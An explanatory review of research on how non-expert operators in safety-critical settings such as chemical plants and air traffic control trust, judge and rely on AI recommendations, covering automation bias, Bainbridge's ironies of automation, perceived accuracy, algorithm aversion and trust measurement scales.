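# Explaining AI recommendations to non-expert operators in safety-critical work

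## What does an operator need explained, and who counts as a non-expert?

A recommender is an AI system that proposes a judgement or action, which a person may accept or reject. Engineers are developing recommenders for chemical plants, air traffic control and other workplaces where a wrong action can injure people or wreck equipment. The operator is the person who does the work there, receives the recommendation and answers for the final decision. Many operators have no training in machine learning, the techniques by which a program derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that looks for ways to give people reasons for such a program's output. Most XAI methods serve the people who build the models and may not suit the operators who must act on the output.

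Suppose a control-room operator at a chemical plant is watching a reactor whose temperature has been rising slowly. An AI system recommends cutting the feed rate by 10 per cent. The operator has two minutes to accept or refuse before the plant's protection system shuts the unit down. An unnecessary cut loses product and may disrupt the equipment downstream, while refusing a necessary one leads to a shutdown at best.

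*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022) breaks such a decision into steps. The AI queries the sensors and generates a suggestion, the human evaluates it and approves or vetoes it, and approved suggestions are executed. At the reactor, thermometers and flow meters supply the readings, a model uses them to make a forecast and then recommends an action, and a valve moves if the operator agrees. The operator knows the sensors and the effects of the action from experience, including which thermometer reads high after cleaning and what a 10 per cent cut does to the next unit. But they cannot see which readings drove the forecast, or whether the model's training data included anything like the present situation.

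A recommender is opaque when the operator cannot inspect or follow how it reaches an output. Deep neural networks, which spread a calculation over very many adjustable numbers, are opaque even to their developers. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) concerns such a network, which detects and classifies faults in a chemical process but does not show why it chose one fault over another.

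In a case much like the reactor's, *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) proposed a system for plants recovering from a malfunction. A planning program searches for a sequence of operations, and a second program, which learns by trial and reward, tests the amounts in a simulation of the plant. The operator receives the procedure, the settings and the chain of reasoning behind them, and uses that reasoning to decide whether to adopt the procedure.

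Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants for *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*. These operators try to keep the kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, near a target of about 30. When it drifts, they plot the related variables up to eight hours back and look for one that has moved. If nothing stands out, they search weeks, months or a year back for a similar situation and see what worked then. Most of the ten knew nothing about how machine-learning models arrive at an output. When given a recommendation, they would naturally ask which variable moved and whether the plant has been in this state before.

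### Three kinds of expertise

Knowledge of a pulp mill, of neural networks, and of the particular program on the screen are three separate kinds of expertise. The third row of the table describes a crowd worker, someone who does short paid tasks online and often takes part in experiments.

| | Machine learning | The task | The particular tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran air traffic controller | Usually little | Years of practice | None on the day it arrives, more with use |
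| Trainee controller | Usually little | Partial | Possibly as much as the veteran, if training includes the tool |
| Crowd worker | Varies, often unmeasured | Often only the study's instructions | The length of the experiment |

Knowledge of the tool is the easiest of the three to overlook. It includes knowing what the recommender's bad advice tends to look like and under which conditions it occurs. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that users have to learn this from experience, because a learned model displays no distinct rules, and that they often get it wrong. Even a veteran's knowledge can go out of date without any visible sign if the system keeps learning or the vendor updates it.

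Researchers have used "non-expert" for all the people in the table. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes air traffic controllers as domain experts, but groups them with "non-expert users" when contrasting them with AI developers. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) uses the word for people who lack knowledge of the subject the AI is classifying, such as a trainee doctor compared with an experienced consultant. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies it to patients, loan applicants and job seekers, who are affected by the decision but have expertise in neither AI nor the field of the decision.

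These differences matter when interpreting experiments. Ford and Keane showed 96 people a classifier's verdicts on handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were familiar, and others were from Kannada, a script of southern India. Response times differed markedly for the unfamiliar script, as did people's views of whether the classifier was correct and whether the explanation helped. Reading digits is very different from safety-critical work, but the experiment shows that knowledge of the task affects how people respond to an explanation. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) provides a likely reason. Non-specialists used explanations to learn about the model's output, and usually found them insufficient, whereas specialists compared the explanations with what they already knew and criticised the model where the two disagreed.

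Results from crowd workers therefore carry over poorly to veteran controllers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and it recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately. In healthcare, by contrast, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most participants had medical training, but most studies did not assess what they knew about machine learning, and only 9 of 116 participant groups had knowledge of both. For operators, the most useful convention is to call someone a non-expert if they lack training in machine learning, and to state their experience of the task separately. The veteran controller and the trainee are then both non-experts, but they have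 very different knowledge to draw on when judging advice.

### What makes the work safety-critical

Explaining a recommendation to a reactor operator differs from explaining a film recommendation because errors have serious and sometimes irreversible consequences, time is short, failures are rare, and one identifiable person is accountable for the outcome. Each of these conditions changes what an explanation has to do.

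Time is the most obvious constraint. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) compare the people who diagnose plant faults. Process engineers have a strong theoretical background and often work on quality or efficiency problems, which allow more time to respond. Operators must usually respond quickly, and their knowledge depends heavily on their experience of that particular plant. In the time available, the system must produce an explanation and the operator must understand it, but Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one XAI publication that had measured how long understanding takes. They present their conclusions as theses from industrial experience that still need testing. Problems also tend to occur together, and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which describes trials in a simulated control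 room, suggests that AI could support even experienced operators when too many alarms go off within a short period.

An operator who sees only one bad recommendation a year has little chance to learn what bad ones have in common, however many good ones they have accepted. Kotriwala and colleagues also expect machine learning in industry mostly to highlight information or recommend a decision, while the human remains responsible for taking it. An operator who may have to justify a cut in feed to a supervisor the next morning needs a reason that makes sense in terms of how the plant works, because "the system advised it" is a weak justification.

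### Who else wants an explanation

The operator has to decide what to do next. Developers, by contrast, want to find and fix a model's faults. Auditors want evidence that the system as a whole meets a rule, and can usually take days to review it. People affected by a decision want to know why it went against them and how to contest it. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, makes a similar distinction for a loan, where the applicant needs to understand the decision while the employee verifying the application needs to know which task comes next.

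Theis and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on what people need to know about AI systems, and one of their examples is a self-steering vessel. Its developers and engineers wanted information about the models and the training data. Operators and crew wanted to know the vessel's current state and intention, the boundary between AI and human control, and when they should intervene. Passengers wanted confirmation that the vessel could detect and avoid other objects. Non-technical users were only occasionally interested in statistical detail about the model.

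A correct explanation can still give an operator nothing to act on. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI systems for factory workers, describes a fatigue monitor whose explanation identifies the angular velocity of a chest-worn motion sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the two strongest predictors of fatigue. A data scientist can use that to check the model, but a supervisor cannot tell from it whether to order a break. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), developers rated manufacturing explanations higher and more uniformly than workers did, and the workers sometimes stumbled over unexplained terms. Participants also wanted a short summary before the detail. The ratings measure whether people like an explanation, not whether they follow the advice or make better decisions.

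### Kinds of explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose definition Theis and colleagues adopt, describes explainability as the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how an AI application comes to its results. A local explanation covers one output, such as advice to cut the feed because coolant flow has fallen over the last ten minutes. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance that it relies mainly on coolant flow and inlet temperature and does not account for maintenance work. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that operators mostly need local explanations, since these help them check a prediction and choose an action in the time they have. That seems right for a reactor operator with two minutes to act. But an operator who already knew that the model does not account for maintenance work would know to distrust even a sensible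 local explanation on a day when fitters had closed a coolant valve.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. People can read some models directly, and researchers call these intrinsically interpretable. One example is a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, which an operator could follow step by step. For a deep neural network, researchers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. Post-hoc explanations may be local or global. Because they are separate from the model's own calculation, they can misdescribe it, and Theis and colleagues cite criticism that some well-established methods do.

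The word "transparency" often stands for all of this. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee, separates two parts of it. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability is backward-looking and covers the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks people under time pressure will rely mainly on display transparency, and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding of the system for later occasions. When operators have time to read an explanation before deciding, both can contribute directly to the decision. The committee also records a more sceptical position, that operators in demanding moments have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so their understanding of it has to come from training beforehand or review afterwards. It lists the question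 for further research.

Display transparency supports situation awareness, a term from the study of pilots and other operators. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies use, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. At the reactor, an operator with all three sees that the temperature is rising, understands that the cooling is failing, and foresees that the unit will reach its limit in two minutes. Knowing the recommender's reasons does not guarantee any of the three. A plot of coolant flow over the past hour may support all of them without explaining the recommender, and the Swedish operators already look for similar contextual information.

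### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. An operator may cut the feed on bad advice although a second thermometer reads normal (an error of commission), or miss a real fault because the recommender raised no warning (an error of omission). According to Endsley, errors of commission can arise because people anchor on the recommendation and gather information around it, which favours evidence that agrees, rather than forming their own view first and then comparing it with the machine's. The human check is then much less independent than it looks on a process diagram.

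Telling operators to check more carefully may not work, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained long before machine learning was used in control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Those are the hardest parts of the job, and the automation has removed the daily work that would have prepared the operator for them.

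Bainbridge argues that manual control skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner and set it oscillating. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because it develops through use and feedback. Operators also need a running picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to acquire it. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations, possibly including today's trainees, could not be expected to have.

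Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and much of it concerns automation that acts by itself. She doubted that giving operators advice solves the problem, though a recommender should reduce it by keeping them involved in each decision. She argued that someone following advice reacts more slowly and with less coordination than someone who has worked out the actions for themselves, and gets no practice in working them out. Checking advice also takes effort. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

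Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement begins. Operators cannot follow how an opaque recommender decides, so they are left with what Bainbridge called monitoring at a "meta-level", which means judging whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, often without a better standard to compare them with.

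## Why can perceived quality matter more than how the recommender works?

An operator who monitors a computer at Bainbridge's meta-level has to judge its recommendations without following how it produces them. Perceived quality is how good the operator believes the recommendations are, which may differ from how good they actually are. The reactor operator can base this belief on what happened after earlier advice, on their own idea of what the reactor needs, and perhaps on a statement in the vendor's manual that the model is right 94 per cent of the time.

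Operators cannot inspect an opaque recommender's mechanism, but they can observe its track record, its visible errors, how often it agrees with them, its stated accuracy and how the screen presents its advice. They base their trust on these observations, and that trust partly determines how they use the advice. If this account is right, people will treat identical advice differently when one source looks better than another, and improvements to the mechanism will not change how operators use the advice until they can see the effects.

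This claim describes what operators do. Whether they should rely on perceived quality depends on how closely it follows actual quality.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Operators' beliefs about the automation shape their trust, and trust contributes to an intention to rely on it, but circumstances affect whether they carry out that intention. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because they have more confidence in their own method. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, so trust should matter a good deal with an opaque recommender.

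### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. Opacity affects them unequally.

| Basis of trust | What it covers | What an operator can learn about an opaque recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, now and in the past, including its reliability and predictability | Much of it, from earlier advice, where the outcomes are visible |
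| Process | How the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Little directly; the operator has to infer it from performance or from explanations |
| Purpose | Why the designers built the system, and whether people are using it as intended | A good deal, if documents and training cover it |

People who don't know how a recommender works infer it from the results they see. An operator who has seen good advice during several start-ups may conclude that the model handles start-ups well in general. Lee and See describe an experiment with a pasteurisation system in which participants rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis of trust. A fault affected the process rating most. Participants apparently took the fault as evidence about how the system worked, as well as about its results.

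Operators can trust automation because they know its purpose, even before it has a track record. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators learned from a written description what the automation was for and began with a high level of trust based on that purpose. On a recommender's first day in a control room, its perceived quality may therefore depend mostly on a manual and a training session. Lee and See add that trust tends to be more volatile when it has a single basis than when it has several. An operator who knows only the recommender's track record may lose confidence quickly when that record worsens.

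### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a model's apparent accuracy alone can change how people use its predictions. Crowd workers in the United States predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each time, they saw a model's prediction after making their own, and could then change their answer. In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same model predictions for the same forty dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases. All of these statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and chosen dates on which all four made the same predictions.

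The switch fraction, the more sensitive of the study's two behavioural measures, was the share of initial disagreements in which a person changed to the model's answer. During the first twenty dates, the model's stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in this measure. People told that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate generally switched more often than those told 60 or 70 per cent, or given no figure. Each person then saw their own score and learned that the model had been right on 80 per cent of the dates so far. Over the remaining twenty dates, stated accuracy explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

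These effects are modest, but everyone received identical advice, so the model's behaviour cannot explain why some people followed it more.

The second experiment, with 757 people, varied how accurate they saw the model be. When they saw it get every date right in the first half, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 per cent still increased use in the second half. When they saw it get only 55 per cent right, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model get 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first twenty dates right, and then all received the same predictions for the other twenty. Both its earlier performance and its stated accuracy, this time 50 or 90 per cent, affected how often they followed it, and the stated accuracy had an effect even among people who had seen it do badly. A vendor's claim can therefore still influence use after people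 have seen twenty outcomes, and a reactor operator may wait years to see that many comparable ones.

Stating a recommender's accuracy may increase people's trust in it even when that accuracy is poor. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people had to detect deception with a machine's help. Statements of the machine's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the figure was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. But in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not raise trust significantly, so stating a figure does not reliably raise trust. Participants in that experiment trusted the machine's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, which suggests that they could partly judge the advice on its content.

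None of these experiments compared appearance with mechanism. Yin and colleagues cite two that come closer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs a model used and whether people could see its workings, and found no evidence that either significantly changed people's willingness to trust its predictions. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting reoffending. The choices depended mostly on the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often on transparency. Both results support the descriptive claim. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that the same two factors affected how well people detected the model's mistakes. The mechanism can therefore affect the quality of a decision even where it has no visible effect on trust.

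### Agreement with the operator's own judgement

An operator often has to judge advice before knowing the outcome, and the most readily available standard is what they would have done themselves. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) provides an unusually clear example of this, although the experiment was designed to compare accuracy with explanations.

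Participants acted as social media administrators. They labelled fifteen tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right on 97, 76 or 3 per cent of tweets. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words, either those that had most influenced the classifier or words the researchers had picked at random. The table gives the mean trust scores from 286 valid questionnaires.

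| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76 per cent | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 per cent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher than every version of a less accurate one. But the procedure Papenmeier and colleagues describe includes no feedback about the correct labels, so participants could judge the classifier only against their own reading of the tweets. Their perception of its accuracy therefore largely reflected how often it agreed with them.

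The researchers trained the worst classifier on reversed labels, so it always gave the opposite answer to the best one. The two were therefore equally predictable, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have got the best classifier's answers by reversing the worst one's. Participants nevertheless rated the worst classifier much less predictable, at about 2 compared with about 3 for the best, because they disagreed with its answers.

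When a recommender identifies offensive tweets, its agreement with a careful reader is a reasonable sign of accuracy, but agreement is a weaker sign when a problem has several good solutions. Conformance is the match between a recommended solution and the operator's own way of solving the problem. Two air traffic controllers may separate the same pair of aircraft safely, one by turning an aircraft and the other by changing its altitude. A recommender that proposes the altitude change may look wrong to the controller who would have turned the aircraft. Similarly, a reactor operator who would have increased the coolant flow may reject sound advice to cut the feed.

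Agreement can also give false reassurance. If the operator and the model rely on the same faulty thermometer, they will agree and both be wrong. A recommender can improve on the operator's decision only when it suggests something different, which is also when its advice looks worst to the operator.

How the operator resolves a disagreement depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control. In one study, a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

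Veterans may not always reject advice more readily than trainees. Lee and See also describe a comparison in which students had more self-confidence than pilots and gave fewer tasks to the automation, which the researcher attributed to the pilots' familiarity with automation. Although experience of the task may make operators more willing to disagree with a tool, they may also become more willing to delegate to it as they get used to it.

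### The advice, the explanation and the interface

"Quality" can refer to the recommended action, the reasons for it or the screen showing both. An operator may find the advice sound and the display excellent but the explanation baffling. These judgements need to be kept separate because a vendor can improve the explanation or the display without improving the advice.

In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) varied the quality of the advice and the explanation independently. 167 crowd workers predicted school pupils' grades with help from one of two neural networks, whose typical errors were 2.9 and 4.1 grade points. Some participants saw which facts about the pupil had raised or lowered the network's prediction, others saw the other network's explanation, and a third group saw none. After thirty practice rounds with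 feedback, participants made a prediction in each new case, saw the network's prediction, and revised their own.

People changed their answers more after seeing the better network's predictions, and only those who worked with that network reduced their errors significantly. Among them, people who saw a matching explanation changed their answers less in response to the advice than people who saw no explanation, but their final errors were lower. Shafti and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered more than the quality of its explanation. They describe the findings as preliminary, and the 167 participants were split across twelve conditions, so each group was small.

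In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, explanations never raised reported trust. They lowered it for the best classifier, whether or not the highlighted words were faithful, meaning they reflected what had produced the output. For the middle classifier, only random words lowered it. With the best classifier, people who saw the influential words abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36 per cent of opportunities, compared with 6 per cent for people who saw no explanation. Those who reported the most trust were misled least often. However, an accurate classifier offers very few such opportunities, and Papenmeier and colleagues think the measure needs validating. The gap between reported trust and behaviour is a reason to compare trust questionnaires with what people do.

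An explanation can also persuade without containing any information. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues made requests of people, giving a meaningful reason, an empty reason or no reason. People complied more often when they heard a reason, and the empty one worked almost as well as the meaningful one. When complying had greater consequences, people paid attention and the content of the reason mattered. This is somewhat reassuring for safety-critical work, but an operator may pay less attention to the fortieth routine recommendation of a shift than to the first.

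The random words in the tweet experiment did not have this persuasive effect, possibly because four arbitrary words look like nonsense, while an empty sentence still reads like a reason. If so, fluent explanations from language models may be harder to dismiss than random highlighting.

An interface can make a system seem accurate even when its output is random. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge moved as they typed, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random each time they typed a word of more than four letters. The median participant rated it 5 out of 7 for accuracy, or "slightly accurate".

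Several participants tested the gauge by typing words such as "father" and "trust" and watching it move, and they often took the results as confirmation that it worked. When the gauge contradicted what they had written, one participant excused it by saying they had not given it enough input, and others suggested that it had detected their underlying mood. Testing did not keep them from being misled, because they were looking for a pattern they already expected.

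The pilot had twelve participants, four of whom helped refine the system, and no comparison group that saw the same gauge without the claim of intelligence. It shows that random output can pass for analysis, but not how often this would happen. Unlike a person asked about their mood, a reactor operator also has instruments to compare the advice against.

### Algorithm aversion

People may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms human judgement, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues summarise experiments in which Dzindolet and colleagues and Dietvorst and colleagues found this effect. One explanation, which Lee and See take from Dzindolet's work, is that people initially expect automation to be perfect, so they judge it harshly for a mistake they would forgive in a colleague.

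Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people used an automated quality monitor to find faulty items on a fictional production line. Nobody told them how accurate the monitor was, but they received feedback as they went. They perceived its accuracy correctly, and their trust settled at a level that corresponded to it, but failures affected their trust more strongly than successes did.

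Paying attention to a system's errors may lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than those who only observed it. Whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the session had no detectable effect on trust. An employer that asks operators to log every bad recommendation will collect valuable data, but the logging may lower perceived quality.

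Aversion is far from universal. Yin and colleagues also cite Logg and colleagues, who found that people sometimes trust a prediction more when they believe it comes from an algorithm than from a human expert. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, as operators usually must. Yin and colleagues' own data suggest that people trust a model more after learning that it made fewer mistakes than they did, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rely more on an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions slightly. Operators might therefore use a recommender more if they could change a 10 per cent cut to 8 per cent than if they could only accept or reject it. This would help only if the advice was good and the adjustments did not make it worse.

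### How perceived quality goes wrong

Perceived quality can be too high or too low. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground without the crew intervening. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. Hearsay can also override what people observe. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

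First impressions last. People who begin with an unreliable system trust it less and use it less even after it improves, whereas trust survives better when a system starts well and then declines. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation, which makes trust adjust gradually towards a new level, describes much of how trust changes after a fault. A simple equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

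where T is trust, P is the level of trust that current performance would support, and τ is the time trust takes to adjust. After a lasting change in performance, trust closes about 63 per cent of the gap in a time τ. In Lee and Moray's experiments, a time-series model built on this idea accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation.

In this simple equation, however, the effect of a bad start fades with time. Lee and See suggest that a feedback loop can make a bad impression last, because people do not use a system they distrust and so see little that could change their minds. The loop is strongest for automation such as a pump controller, whose behaviour operators see only when they hand over control. A recommender displays its advice even to operators who reject it, so they can still learn from it if they keep reading the advice and later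 find out whether it was right.

Operators often have difficulty telling whether a recommendation was correct. If an operator follows advice to cut a reactor's feed and the temperature falls, the advice appears to have worked, but the temperature might have fallen anyway. The operator can see what the reactor would have done without the cut only by refusing the advice, and few operators would refuse advice that seems sound just to find out. They can therefore remember unnecessary cuts as successes.

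When errors are rare, operators also have trouble judging a recommender's accuracy from experience. Suppose one recommender is wrong 5 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and that errors occur independently. The chance of twenty correct recommendations in a row is 36 per cent for the worse one (0.95²⁰) and 82 per cent for the better one (0.99²⁰), so such a run is only weak evidence of which one an operator is using. In practice, errors are likely to cluster in unusual conditions, so a long record from normal operation is even weaker evidence of how the recommender will perform in an emergency.

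### When is it reasonable to go by perceived quality?

The usual standard for how much operators should trust a system is calibrated trust. *The more you know* (2019), a paper on automated driving, describes this as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. By that standard, operators may reasonably rely on perceived quality where it matches actual quality. An inspector who sees hundreds of similar parts a day, and soon learns from a measurement which ones were faulty, is well placed to form an accurate impression. This is harder for the reactor operator, who sees one serious event a year and has no clear view of what would have happened otherwise.

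An accurate general impression of a system does not establish whether a particular recommendation is sound. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) observe that research on decision support has mainly explained how people come to trust a system and has neglected how to evaluate individual recommendations. They propose a way to evaluate recommendations from large language models without examining how the models work. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, then change details that should not affect the decision, such as the order of the options, then make the situation more specific, and then extend it to related situations. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two stages receives the lowest rating, and one that survives every stage receives the highest.

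Vardi and Sedoc applied the procedure to choices between two options. In all seven models, independent people tended to agree more on the recommendations with higher ratings, and the relationship was significant in six. Human agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and a model can be consistently wrong. But the procedure gives an operator evidence about a specific recommendation, which a general reputation for accuracy cannot provide. It has yet to prove useful in a control room, where the question would concern a changing physical process and the operator might need an answer within two minutes.

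### When knowledge of the mechanism helps

A track record shows how well the recommender works in the conditions where it has been used. Suppose the chemical plant switches to a supplier whose raw material reacts faster. The recommender may have given two hundred good recommendations with the old material, and the operator will trust it because of them. If the operator knows that the engineers trained the model only on data from the old material, they have reason to doubt it before it makes its first mistake. Perceived quality would fall only after some bad advice, which may be too late to prevent an accident in the reactor.

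Lee and See similarly argue that trust in automation in general should vary with the situation as well as with the system's long-term average performance, because weather or poor maintenance can degrade performance and make reliance inappropriate. After a software update, too, the operator's trust is based on how the previous version performed.

Knowing an imperfect system's faults can also help operators use it. In experiments reviewed by Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can work around a systematic fault, and people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that the recommender overestimates the temperature after a thermometer has been cleaned can discount its advice for that hour and use it for the rest of the week. Without that knowledge, the same errors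 would look random, and the operator might stop using the recommender.

The useful knowledge in these examples is limited to which measurements the model uses, which conditions its training data included, and where it is known to fail. An operator can learn this without studying neural networks, and it helps more in the control room than knowing how the network combines its inputs. It is also the starting point for teaching the error boundary, the conditions under which the recommender tends to be wrong.

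Somebody still has to examine how the recommender works, and operators may want to know who has done so. *Examining the Impact of Algorithm Awareness on Wikidata's Recommender System Recoin* (Benjamin, Müller-Birn and Razniewski, 2020) tested three interfaces for a tool that suggests missing facts to the editors of an open database. The 105 participants cared less about how the result was calculated than about who or what was judging it. With the interactive interface, people who understood the system better also tended to trust it more, though Benjamin and colleagues regard their results as inconclusive. Editing a database is not safety-critical work, but an operator can reasonably leave the recommender's inner workings to the engineers who validated it, as long as the operator knows which conditions they tested.

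## How is operators' trust measured?

Perceived quality affects the use of a recommender partly through trust, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure trust in AI this way. Questionnaires measure an operator's attitude, so researchers need other evidence to establish whether the operator follows the advice and whether following it is wise.

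### Disposition and experience

Scharowski and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust, the most common one in this research. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because trust is an attitude, a study that records only whether people accept advice measures reliance rather than trust. The definition also implies that the person has something to lose. A crowd worker who risks only a ten-cent bonus is hardly vulnerable, so their "trust" rating may be little more than an estimate of the AI's accuracy.

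An operator's trust in a recommender depends partly on attitudes formed before it arrives. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes a three-layer model of trust by Hoff and Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk and time pressure. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. If one reactor operator is suspicious of all new software and another welcomes it, they will give different trust scores on the recommender's first day, before either has seen it make a recommendation.

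Researchers measure operators' disposition to trust with questions about automation in general. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a scale for people's potential for complacency, which covers everyday devices such as cash machines. If researchers measure disposition before operators first use the recommender, they can later estimate how much of the operators' trust was already there. Without that measurement, they may not be able to tell whether low trust scores reflect a poor recommender or a sceptical workforce.

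### Jian and colleagues' scale

The most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI is one that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. They started with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described what trust and distrust meant to them and sorted the words, which left 96. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Other participants compared pairs of words for similarity, and Jian and colleagues used the resulting clusters to write the questionnaire's twelve statements.

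Respondents rate each of twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, for instance that the system is dependable, and five are unfavourable, for instance that the respondent is wary of it. Many researchers reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all twelve into one trust score.

Jian and colleagues justified a single score for trust and distrust by showing that words' average trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of about −0.95. But this result concerns the meanings of words. An operator can be confident in a recommender during steady running and wary of it during start-up, even though "confident" and "wary" are close to opposites.

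Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on attitudes to AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with the AI performing well in one and failing in the other. The failures included a chatbot stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and a car that seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. Scores on the scale differed clearly between good and bad performance. The competent chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the incompetent one averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust.

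Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well the correlations among answers match those that one or two underlying attitudes would produce. A single score fit the answers much less well than two scores. The table shows two common measures of fit.

| | Usual target | One score | Separate trust and distrust scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
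| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

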